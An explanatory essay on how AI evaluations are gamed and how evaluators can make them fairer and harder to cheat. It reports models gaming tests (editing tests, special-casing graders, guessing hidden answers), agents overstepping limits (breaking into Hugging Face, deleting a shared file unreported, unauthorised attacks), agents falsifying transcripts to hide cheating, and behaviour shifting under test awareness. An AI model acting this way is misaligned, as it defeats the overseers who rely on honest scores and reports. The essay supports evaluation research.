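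The two definitions can classify the same run differently. GPT-4o, one of the agents mentioned earlier, crashed a server in a CAISI security test by flooding it with random data instead of exploiting a particular flaw in it. CAISI counts this as cheating. But its prompt at the time didn't tell models they had to use the flaw, and the server was their intended target, so the run probably wouldn't count as cheating under AISI's definition.

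A model can also break a stated rule without violating the evaluator's intent. The old instructions for the same benchmark told models not to look up any additional information about the flaw, but CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download the target's source code, as human researchers often do.

CAISI has since rewritten the instructions. Models may now download the source code, and an attack that doesn't use the flaw counts as a failure. The flooding is now ruled out under both definitions, and the download is allowed. The clearer wording also reduced false alarms when CAISI reviewed transcripts.

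For a capability score, the task's intent is the better test, since flooding a server doesn't show that GPT-4o can exploit the flaw. But readers will take a published cheating rate as a judgement of the model's conduct, and it is unfair to blame a model for breaking a rule that nobody stated. Transformer reports that OpenAI partly attributes Sol's behaviour to reading instructions too permissively. An evaluator can test that explanation only by stating the rules clearly and seeing whether the model still breaks them.

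### What reviewers find in transcripts

AISI tested five models on cybersecurity tasks that required finding a hidden string in a simulated computer system. Nobody prompted the models to cheat, but all five tried. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
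| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4's figure comes from 67 of 475 runs. If AISI ran the other models about as often, the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance, while the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and thinks training methods matter a lot. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also found mixed evidence, with more capable models cheating more on some benchmarks and less on at least one.

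AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious. They didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often said the action was allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes be a genuine misunderstanding. Their written reasoning didn't reliably reveal the cheating either. According to The Decoder, Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases, and Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning about it in 87%.

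AISI therefore had a language model review the full record of each run, revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and tested it on cheating that people had found by hand. The rates count attempts to cheat, and they may be too low because the monitor can still miss cases. AISI staff review transcripts before publishing capability results, and they know of no successful cheat in those results.

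CAISI found that attempts to cheat were much more common than successful cheating on most of its benchmarks. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed five with code that didn't properly fix the problem, and o3 passed two after looking up a later version of the code. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, every model tried to guess the hidden string at least once, and some did so in most of their runs, but no guess worked. If CAISI counted these failed guesses as cheating, some models would have a very high cheating rate.

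In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), CAISI gave three model reviewers each transcript, a rubric with examples and the intended solution. Each reviewer rated from 1 to 10 its confidence that the evaluated model had cheated, and CAISI reported cases that averaged at least 5. People then checked every successful cheat.

Long transcripts are still hard for model reviewers. Meta's HackBench, a benchmark from October 2026, tests whether a reviewer can find the exact commands an agent used to cheat. 杨 (2026) reports in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* that the median transcript has over a million characters and a single cheating command. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many cheating commands it found with how many of its accusations were right. Noticing that a run contains cheating is easier than finding the command,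 so the score doesn't mean that reviewers miss a third of cheating runs. Researchers inserted the cheats in 128 of the 169 transcripts, and real cheats may look different.

Missed cheats inflate even the strictest score. In the 100-run example, if the monitor misses 10 of the 30 cheats, the score rises from 50% to 60%, because the evaluator counts those 10 as honest successes.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the newest comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It tests 20 models in 25 scenarios and reports how often each one cheats. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a cheating rate of 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

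Gray Swan's cheating rates include some behaviour that has little to do with fooling a grader. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. Gray Swan's rates are therefore not comparable with AISI's, but they do differ widely between models on the same scenarios.

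A model may also behave well in one kind of test and badly in another. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, made unauthorised attacks more often than Sol or GPT-5.5. AISI had turned off the classifiers that normally block such activity, so the result shows what the model attempts without them.

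### Do rigid tests provoke cheating?

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the task descriptions. In one problem, the correct count was 2 but the altered test required 3. The agents could read and edit the tests, but were told not to change them and to stop if they found a faulty one. The altered tests were so rigid that they rejected every correct solution, which meant an agent could pass only by cheating.

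GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other, though neither kind could be passed without cheating. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the result it required. On LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems, GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one wrong value.

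The instructions greatly affected cheating on the shorter problems. GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time on tasks with contradictory tests when instructed to follow the description and leave the tests alone. Adding an instruction to stop and explain any faulty test lowered GPT-5's rate to 1% and o3's to 33%. On the SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

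Zhong and colleagues got better results there by letting agents end a run by submitting a phrase that asked for human help. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though the option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Scores on the original, solvable tasks fell only slightly. The option resembles credit for "I don't know" on a factual test, because the model no longer has to choose between a false answer and continued failure.

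Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating but also lowered scores on the original tasks. Letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the average pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the average cheating rate on the impossible tasks from 33% to 38%.

*ImpossibleBench* doesn't measure how often the same models cheat when the tests are fair, so it can't show how much of the cheating the faulty tests caused. Other evidence suggests that models cheat more when they are stuck. Rogero cites a benchmark by Thaman in which some models cheated on harder versions of tasks but not on the standard ones. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents routinely took deceptive or unauthorised actions on hard tasks.

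Two incidents in 2026 involved impossible tasks. In one, AISI accidentally made a cybersecurity task impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off an alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

In the other, much larger incident, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the activity mostly to agents whose tasks turned out to be impossible. They aimed to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could get it to pass them, and this seems to have been a stronger motive than stealing answers.

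Neither incident shows how similar agents would have behaved on solvable tasks. Still, evaluators have good reason to check that each task can be solved before using it to measure ability. They can also use impossible tasks to test conduct, since users will sometimes ask for things that can't be done. They should report those results separately.

### Deterrence and concealment

A penalty can make cheating a losing strategy. Suppose an undetected cheat earns 1 point, and the evaluator detects cheating with probability d and deducts P points for it. The average return from cheating is

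(1 − d) − dP

If the evaluator detects half of all cheats, cheating earns an average of 0.5 points with no penalty, 0 with a penalty of 1 and −4 with a penalty of 9. An honest attempt at an impossible task earns 0, so it scores higher than cheating only if the penalty is above 1.

But a larger penalty also makes avoiding detection more valuable. If a model learns to hide its cheating so that d falls from 0.5 to 0.1, its average return rises by 0.4 × (1 + P), which is 0.4 points with no penalty and 4 points with a penalty of 9. A heavy penalty also lowers an honest model's score more when the monitor wrongly flags it for cheating.

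These incentives affect a model only if a developer uses the score in training or the model considers how the evaluator will grade it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident did consider how they would be graded. According to METR, they found a way to produce the required answers within hours, but expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for using an improper method. Many then looked for ways to disguise what they had done. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified entries, though all the falsifications it saw were small in scale.

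OpenAI's scorer didn't perform this check, but the expectation of disqualification alone led agents to try to hide their cheating instead of stopping. However, many had impossible tasks, so they couldn't have passed honestly. The same expectation might have a better effect on a model that can do the work.

Rejecting a cheat may also have less effect when other agents can see the cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments in which agents could see their teammates' work. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. In experiments that changed only the label, most agents copied even a cheat marked as rejected. The agents saw another agent's work rejected, so these results don't show how they would respond to being penalized themselves.

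Evidence from training suggests that penalising a model's actions is safer than penalising its reasoning. In 2025, Baker and others found that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide that reasoning and keep cheating. Rogero describes a 2026 study by Alibaba's Qwen team in which penalties for specific patterns of cheating activity reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. A model penalised for its actions could still learn to cheat in ways that the monitor doesn't recognise.

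Anthropic has tried a different approach, inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that exploiting loopholes is allowed. The idea is that exploiting a loophole then counts as following instructions, so the training doesn't also reward disobedience. Anthropic's researchers had found that models that learned to cheat in training became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Rogero considers inoculation prompting one of the more successful remedies, but nobody fully understands why it works, and later research has found gaps.

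METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's cheating was so easy to see. OpenAI had not trained the model to make its reasoning look innocent, and had shared its own records of misconduct. METR would be more worried if a future model showed far fewer lapses, because it might have learned to evade detection. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% could reflect better behaviour, better concealment or both.

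When a score is only reported and not used for training, a reasonable default is to fail any run in which the evaluator detects cheating. Heavy penalties in training are riskier, and make sense only if the developer can detect most cheating from the model's actions and has checked that the monitor rarely flags honest runs.

### Reporting every score and rerunning the task

An evaluator can publish the score under each rule. METR published all three estimates for Sol, and other evaluators could do the same and add a separate cheating rate. For the 100-run example, the report would give scores of 50%, 71% and 80%, with cheating in 30% of runs. The 50% score alone wouldn't distinguish this model from one that never cheats and fails half the tasks. The report should also state the rules the model received, whether the cheating rate includes failed attempts, and what share of known cheats the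 monitor caught.

The evaluator can find out which score is closest to the truth by closing the loophole and running the cheated tasks again. If the model honestly passes 6 of 30 new attempts, h is about 0.2 and the honest success rate is about 56%. Before rerunning the tasks, the evaluator should confirm that the repaired versions still accept a correct solution. The evaluator should also review the new transcripts, because agents often look for another shortcut when the first one is blocked. For METR's long tasks, a precise answer would require repeated runs, which could be expensive.

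A different experiment could show whether penalties deter cheating or teach concealment. A developer would train two copies of a model, one with the penalty and one without, and test both on loopholes that the training monitor didn't cover. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) provides a way to do this. It adds loopholes to Terminal-Bench tasks and automatically detects when an agent uses one, so the result doesn't depend on a reviewer reading the transcript. If the penalised copy used the planted loopholes less often, that would be evidence of deterrence, unless it had recognised them as traps. If it used them just as often but a transcript reviewer caught it less, the penalty would have taught it to conceal its cheating.

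## How much should developers and models know about the test?

Planted loopholes can test honesty only if neither the model nor its developer knows where they are. But it is fair to penalise a model for using them only if someone has told it the rule against doing so. Ordinary tests also involve a conflict between secrecy and disclosure. Outsiders need to see the tasks and the grader to find mistakes in them, but a developer who sees them can train a model to pass.

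An AI evaluator can decide separately whether to publish the scoring rule, the kind of task and the items, meaning the exact tasks and their answers. Learner drivers, similarly, usually know how the examiner will mark them and which manoeuvres to practise, but not the exact route. Most of the damage from disclosure comes from publishing the items. Publishing the scoring rule carries little risk, because a model told the penalty for a wrong answer still has to identify which of its answers are wrong.

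### What public items cost

One of the 31 almost impossible SWE-bench Verified tasks that GPT-5.2 passed came from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The hidden tests required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. In reasoning that OpenAI published, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1 or 4.2.

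A model that has memorized an arbitrary hidden requirement can meet it most easily, so a rigid test increases the advantage of contamination. Suppose 16 of a benchmark's 100 tasks have such requirements, and two models can each properly repair 80% of the faults, both in those 16 tasks and in the rest. A model that has never seen the original solutions fails all 16 and scores about 67. A model that has memorized the requirements scores 80. Fixing the tests would remove this 13-point advantage, even if the second model still had everything memorized.

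To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, with up to 15 turns to draw out details. All three reproduced some original fixes or task text. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task's description and fix when given only its identification number. These results prove that the models had seen some tasks, but they don't show how much that raised their scores. A failed attempt wouldn't prove that a model hadn't seen a task, because it may have memorized the solution without reproducing it when questioned.

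An agent with internet access can also find answers during the test. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Search-Time Data Contamination* at Scale AI, a company that sells training data and runs evaluations. For about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, three search agents from Perplexity found copies with the answers on Hugging Face. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions in the study's benchmarks fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the effect on the whole exam is about half a point (0.034 × 15), which matters mainly for close rankings. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

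Older benchmarks have had more time to spread. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* that an agent could retrieve answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. They estimated that leaked answers inflated scores by up to 4% on a 149-question subset of Humanity's Last Exam. That estimate is uncertain because the agent found explicit answers to only three of those questions, which could add at most 2 percentage points. The comparison also assumes that questions with and without leaks were equally hard.

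Blocking one website doesn't stop a model from finding answers on others. CAISI found that GPT-5 had solved some Cybench hacking challenges by downloading walkthroughs that competitors or organisers had posted. OpenAI recommends that evaluators protect published test items with passwords, and that developers filter their training data for canary strings, unique markers that identify test files. But encryption may not stop a capable agent. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model sometimes recognised that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, and decrypted the answers.

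### Contamination that a private test doesn't prevent

Keeping test items private stops a model from training on them, but *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes four other ways information can inflate a score.

| Type | What gives the model an advantage | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | It trained on the test item. | Keep the item private. |
| Derivative | It trained on the source of the item, such as a published medical case. | Check the sources, or write questions that require combining several. |
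| Temporal | It trained on the outcome it is supposed to predict. | Ask about events after its training data ends. |
| Distributional | It trained on many items with the same pattern. | Change names, numbers and irrelevant details, and compare scores. |
| Acquired | It found the answer during the test. | Isolate the agent and read its transcript. |

A private medical test built from published case reports could be contaminated from the day it is written, because models may already have trained on those reports. Precautions against models finding answers during the test also have to be checked on every run, because the same benchmark may leak answers in one environment but not in another.

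Angulo and colleagues propose a short disclosure form to accompany each score, with "unknown" as an acceptable entry. Outsiders can't inspect the training data of most commercial models, so "unknown" will often be the honest answer. None of the documents in their audit addressed all five types. The two people who classified the documents often disagreed, so the audit's more detailed percentages are less reliable.

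### How developers can benefit

A developer can also raise a score without training on any test item, by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Meta tested 27 private variants there before it released Llama 4, and Arena didn't require developers to publish the results of such tests.

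Identical models get different ratings by chance. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. The margins of error overlapped, so the gap was noise, but a developer could still have published the higher score. If 27 identical copies each had a standard error of 10 points, the highest-scoring one would on average land about 20 points above their true rating.

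LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates that choosing the best of 50 tests adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that these figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It also said that its testing policy was public and open to every developer.

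The two sides are partly measuring different things. The operators' 11 points come from luck, which new votes correct, but the simulation also allowed for real differences between variants, which new votes would confirm. If one variant suits Arena's voters better, its higher rating accurately measures their preferences, and the operators welcome testing that helps developers find such a model. The rating misleads a buyer who takes it as evidence that the model is accurate, especially if the developer tuned the variants to please voters.

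Access to Arena's data can help with that tuning. Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, and its win rate on the related benchmark ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model gained little on other tasks. Arena's operators pointed out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and a model judge, so the experiment doesn't show how Arena's human voters would respond. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

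Arena has since changed some of its rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, a model's score based on pre-release votes stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that gets a score listed before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Arena also publishes a list of retired models. But developers can still test several variants and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every result permanently and limiting each developer to, for example, three variants at a time.

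A developer may gain an advantage just from knowing the kind of task. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR published a description of each task in HCAST, the main source of tasks for its time horizons. Only 14 of the tasks behind the 2025 estimates took people between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models were then improving. Many tasks of about that length were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning jobs, so a developer could buy or generate similar problems for training. Passing one more of the 14 tasks would raise a model's success rate in that range by about 7 percentage points.

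The post doesn't accuse any developer of doing this, and it notes that they have other reasons to train models for cybersecurity and machine learning. Such training might also make a model better at those jobs, in which case its score would be accurate for cybersecurity contests but too high for software work in general. In the comments, a METR employee showed that the exponential trend didn't depend on the curve METR had fitted. A researcher on the original study agreed that the small number and narrow range of tasks were among the main reasons people read too much into the results. METR later expanded the set, but by early 2026 it was again almost too easy to measure the leading models.

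The agent software around a model can also supply answers. The company that stored encrypted Terminal-Bench solutions inside its agent could not have done so if the test items had been private. For a public test, the evaluator can inspect the developer's agent software or run every model in the evaluator's own software. The evaluator should attribute the score to the specific combination of model and software tested.

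### What secrecy costs

OpenAI's engineers could find the faulty tests in SWE-Bench Pro because they could read its public tasks. If all the tasks had been secret, only the benchmark's owners could have found them, and other developers would have had no way to tell whether a model failed because it was weak or because the test was broken.

The owner of a private test may also have business reasons to favour some models. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) notes that Scale AI ranked models from OpenAI and Cohere while listing both companies as customers. The paper suggests that evaluators disclose such relationships and keep the people who produce training data separate from those who grade models.

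Graders can be biased without anyone intending it. Bansal and Maini had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stand in for the staff of two data companies. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a smaller model on each set of answers. When grading, Claude preferred the copy trained on its own answers in 60.9% of comparisons, while GPT-4o preferred that copy in 49.3%. Neither copy had trained on the test questions. Human graders may have weaker or stronger biases, but outsiders can't check when the test is private.

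Secrecy can also be unfair to the model. CAISI failed GPT-4o for flooding a server, although the instructions hadn't ruled that out. The instructions now forbid it, but CAISI still keeps some tasks in its version of CVE-Bench private. An evaluator can therefore tell a model what counts as success without telling its developer which problems will appear.

### When the model recognises the test

Models may recognize a test even if it is private. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues showed 12 models records of tests and of real use, and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. In each family of closed models, the newest model did best. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that Chinese models went from recognizing almost no tests to nearly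 matching US models within months.

A model can recognise a test when asked without thinking about it unprompted or behaving differently because of it. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. METR says that AI systems typically know when someone is testing them and behave better as a result. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%, and another that found a model's remarks about being tested had little effect on what it did.

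The newest models may react more strongly to being told they are in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to the prompt of a task with a planted shortcut, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

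*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) found a difference in the opposite direction, with all six models studied doing worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling the models they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what it was testing changed their results substantially. True and false descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The gaps between tests and real use were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose.

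These results may be compatible. A model that suspects a test of honesty may behave more honestly, while one that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may push past a warning. An evaluator who knows only that a model recognised the test therefore can't tell whether the model's score is too high or too low. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 for leaving this unclear. In 43% of the audit transcripts, signals inside the model linked awareness of a test to one of its choices, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, but Anthropic didn't report how those choices changed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

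A model that recognizes a familiar test may remember or look up the answers, which weakens the case for publishing the items. Secrecy also has limits, because hiding the items doesn't hide the artificial setting, and a model that isn't told the test's purpose may guess it wrongly.

How much to tell the model depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. In a test of ability, stating the objective makes the model less likely to fail because it misunderstood the task. In a test of conduct, telling the model "we are checking whether you obey warnings" would limit the test to measuring whether it can obey them when reminded. For a conduct test, the evaluator should give the model the rules that a real user or employer would give it, and compare the results with records of real use. METR is considering highly realistic simulations, but doesn't know whether they will be feasible.

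### Public rules and private items

A reasonable compromise is to publish the scoring rule, a general description of the tasks and a few sample items with their graders, while keeping the scored items private. The description shouldn't give those items away. An evaluator with only 14 tasks in an important range should write more tasks before describing each one.

Private test items don't stay private forever. A developer that hosts its own model on Arena receives every prompt sent to that model, just as it receives the items in any test an evaluator runs through its service. Evaluators can ask the developer not to store or train on the items, but may be unable to check whether it does. They should therefore replace the items regularly. Publishing the retired items would let outsiders find faulty tests and correct old scores, though only after people had used those scores.

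Testing agents on new questions can show how much they relied on memory to answer the old ones. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* compares three models on BrowseComp and on LiveBrowseComp, a newer benchmark with time-sensitive questions. On BrowseComp, the agents solved many questions in a few search steps, apparently by checking an answer they already knew. On LiveBrowseComp, they searched for much longer. The new questions may also be harder, so the longer searches alone don't prove that the agents had memorised the old answers.

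Renewing a test generally creates that uncertainty, because scores can fall either because there is less contamination or because the questions are harder. The evaluator can reduce the uncertainty by keeping some items from the previous version and testing older models on the new items. This takes extra runs, and developers sometimes withdraw older models.

Independent auditors can check the items before anyone relies on the scores. They need access to the tasks, graders and transcripts, and shouldn't sell training data to the developers under test. They can check a random sample instead of every item. If 10% of the items are faulty, an auditor who checks 29 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty item. If an auditor checks 100 at random and finds 10 faulty, then probably between about 5% and 17% of the whole set is faulty. Auditors can leak items, so the evaluator should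 limit how many people see the full set.

### Comparing public and private scores

A long-running comparison could show how much protection private items provide. An evaluator would write 1,000 items, publish a randomly chosen half and keep the rest private. Because the split is random, models trained before publication should do about equally well on both halves. The evaluator would then test new models on both halves for several years, without letting them search the web.

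For a model that scores 80% on both halves, the standard error of the gap is about 2.5 points, so a gap of less than 5 points could easily be chance. If later models scored 85% on the public half and 75% on the private half, exposure to the published items would probably explain the gap. If the gap stayed near zero, the evaluator could publish more items for outsiders to scrutinize, but would first have to check that the private half hadn't leaked too, for instance by testing the models on newly written items.

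Training aimed at this kind of task would raise both scores, so the comparison wouldn't detect it. To detect it, the evaluator would need a third set of tasks that came from the same line of work but that the published description didn't cover. If models improved on both original halves but not on the third set, the description had probably given developers too much help.

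## Can one evaluation be both fair and hard to game?

Some evaluators think grading involves a trade-off, because a looser test passes more bad work and a stricter one rejects more good work. Others think both errors usually come from a poor test, and that improving the test reduces both.

There is evidence for each view. CAISI found that overly permissive rules let agents cheat, while overly restrictive ones keep them from using legitimate methods. But OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro found some tests that were too strict and others that were too weak, so a benchmark can have both faults at once. Sometimes a repair has no obvious downside. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its grading of SciCode, a programming benchmark, so that correct code would no longer fail for being slow, which doesn't help incorrect code pass.

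### Moving the pass mark and improving the check

Suppose a grader marks every submission out of 100. When plotted, the marks for valid work form a bell curve that peaks at 70, and the marks for invalid work form one that peaks at 50. Both curves have a standard deviation of 10, so they overlap. The pass mark is a vertical line on the plot, and work to the right of it passes.

| Check | Pass mark | Valid work rejected | Invalid work passed |
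|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55 | 7% | 31% |
| Original | 60 | 16% | 16% |
| Original | 65 | 31% | 7% |
| More informative | 60 | 2% | 2% |

Moving the line reduces one error but increases the other. In the last row, the grader has more information about each submission, which halves the spread of the marks, so the hills barely overlap and both errors fall.

CAISI made this second kind of improvement when it used language models to look for cheating in hacking challenges. The models often mistook legitimate solutions for unintended ones, but became much more reliable once CAISI gave them the intended solutions. Raising the threshold for flagging a solution would also have reduced false alarms, but the models would have missed more real cheating.

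However, a model in training can learn what earns marks, which moves the invalid hill to the right. Extra information therefore keeps helping only if it is hard to fake. An agent can easily learn to sound confident, but faking a bank's record that a customer received $40 is much harder.

### What the pass mark should be

Let A be the cost of a false acceptance and B the cost of a false rejection. If a submission has a probability q of being valid, accepting it costs (1 − q)A on average and rejecting it costs qB. Accepting is cheaper when

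q > A / (A + B)

In a research ranking, a false acceptance and a false rejection each change a model's score by one task, so it is reasonable to treat them as equally harmful and accept work that is more than 50% likely to be valid. A bigger concern is whether the grader makes the same errors for every model. In a decision to release a model, a false acceptance could do far more damage. If it is 99 times as harmful as a false rejection, the grader should accept only work that is more than 99% likely to be valid.

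In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. By cancelling the release, OpenAI gave up what people expected to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

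If OpenAI had averaged ability and alignment into one score, greater ability could have offset the deception. But deception is more dangerous in a model that is better at working unaided, so this is a good case for a separate limit on deception.

Such a rejection is hard to check afterwards. A model that passes by mistake may cause an incident that people notice, but nobody sees how a shelved model would have behaved in public use. A developer could partly make up for this missing evidence by running the same tests on older models whose record in public use it already knows.

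### Giving rejected work a second look

Suppose 700 of 1,000 submissions are valid. Strict tests reject 140 of the valid ones and pass 15 of the 300 invalid ones. To be fairer, the evaluator has people review the 425 rejections. The reviewers accept 90% of the valid ones, so only 14 valid submissions remain rejected. They also wrongly pass 4% of the 285 invalid ones, or about 11, so the number of invalid submissions accepted rises from 15 to about 26.

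The test is now much less punitive but easier to game, because bad work gets a second chance to pass. With the review, the test accepts 126 more valid submissions and 11.4 more invalid ones, so the review is worthwhile only if a false acceptance does less than about 11 times as much harm as a false rejection.

To reduce both errors, the evaluator has to review the passes too. Suppose reviewers overturn a pass only on clear evidence, catching 80% of the invalid passes and wrongly removing 1% of the valid ones. They would then remove 12 of the 15 invalid submissions and about 6 of the 560 valid ones.

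| Procedure | Submissions reviewed | Valid work rejected | Invalid work passed | Total cost if A = 1, B = 1 | Total cost if A = 20, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict tests only | 0 | 140 | 15 | 155 | 440 |
| Review of rejections | 425 | 14 | about 26 | 40 | 542 |
| Review of rejections and passes | 1,000 | about 20 | about 14 | 34 | 308 |

When a false acceptance is 20 times as costly, reviewing only the rejections is worse than having no review.

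The demand for clear evidence matters because if reviewers treated passes as they treat rejections, accepting 90% of valid work and 4% of invalid work, they would throw out 56 good submissions to remove about 14 bad ones. The strict tests would have no effect on the result, because reviewers would decide every case with the same error rates whether or not the work had passed the tests.

The difference grows when somebody finds a loophole. Suppose an agent uses one to get half of the 300 invalid submissions past the tests. If people review only rejections, they never see those 150, and 156 invalid submissions are accepted in total. If they also review passes and still catch 80% of the invalid ones there, the total falls to 36.

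Reviewing everything takes a lot of work, so evaluators often use a quick filter to choose what people read. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag never got a close review. Reviewing a random sample of them would have shown roughly how many faults the filter missed. CAISI deliberately had its reviewers flag too much at first, such as every internet search, and then removed the false alarms. It reasoned that a false alarm is easier to correct than a cheat that nobody flagged.

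Evaluators testing for dangerous abilities also need to read the failed runs. The UK AI Security Institute examined 6,390 transcripts of nine models attempting hacking tasks. One model refused in at least 30% of its attempts, usually by submitting an apology as its answer. The grader was right to fail those runs, but they were not evidence that the model couldn't do the tasks.

### A test for an agent that issues refunds

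The shop described earlier wanted an agent to issue refunds without supervision. It can build its test from parts of all four approaches, and official guidance covers much of the procedure. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced NIST's draft guidelines in January 2026. These voluntary guidelines cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and reporting the results. In July, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) built on that draft. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union. It doesn't cover writing new tests or the special problems of agents, but many of its practices also suit the shop.

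The guidance starts with the purpose of the evaluation. A company that uses AI to screen job applicants might care most about not missing strong candidates, or about filtering out weak ones, and the two aims need different scoring. The shop wants to know whether the agent can handle refunds of up to $100 without an employee checking each one.

Next, the shop lists the few things the agent must never do: send money to an account that didn't pay for the order, reveal one customer's details to another, refund more than $100 without approval, or alter the record of its own actions. CAISI recommends that the instructions state all the rules the evaluator will enforce and no others, and it now puts them in labelled blocks, separate from hints. The shop should do the same.

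Some current benchmarks have limits of this kind. AutomationBench-AA, which tests agents on office software, gives no credit for a task in which the agent violates a guardrail, according to Artificial Analysis. But an agent that leaked a customer's details in one task out of 100 could still score 99% under such a rule. The shop needs a stricter rule, under which any confirmed violation stops the launch until somebody has fixed the cause and the agent has passed on new messages.

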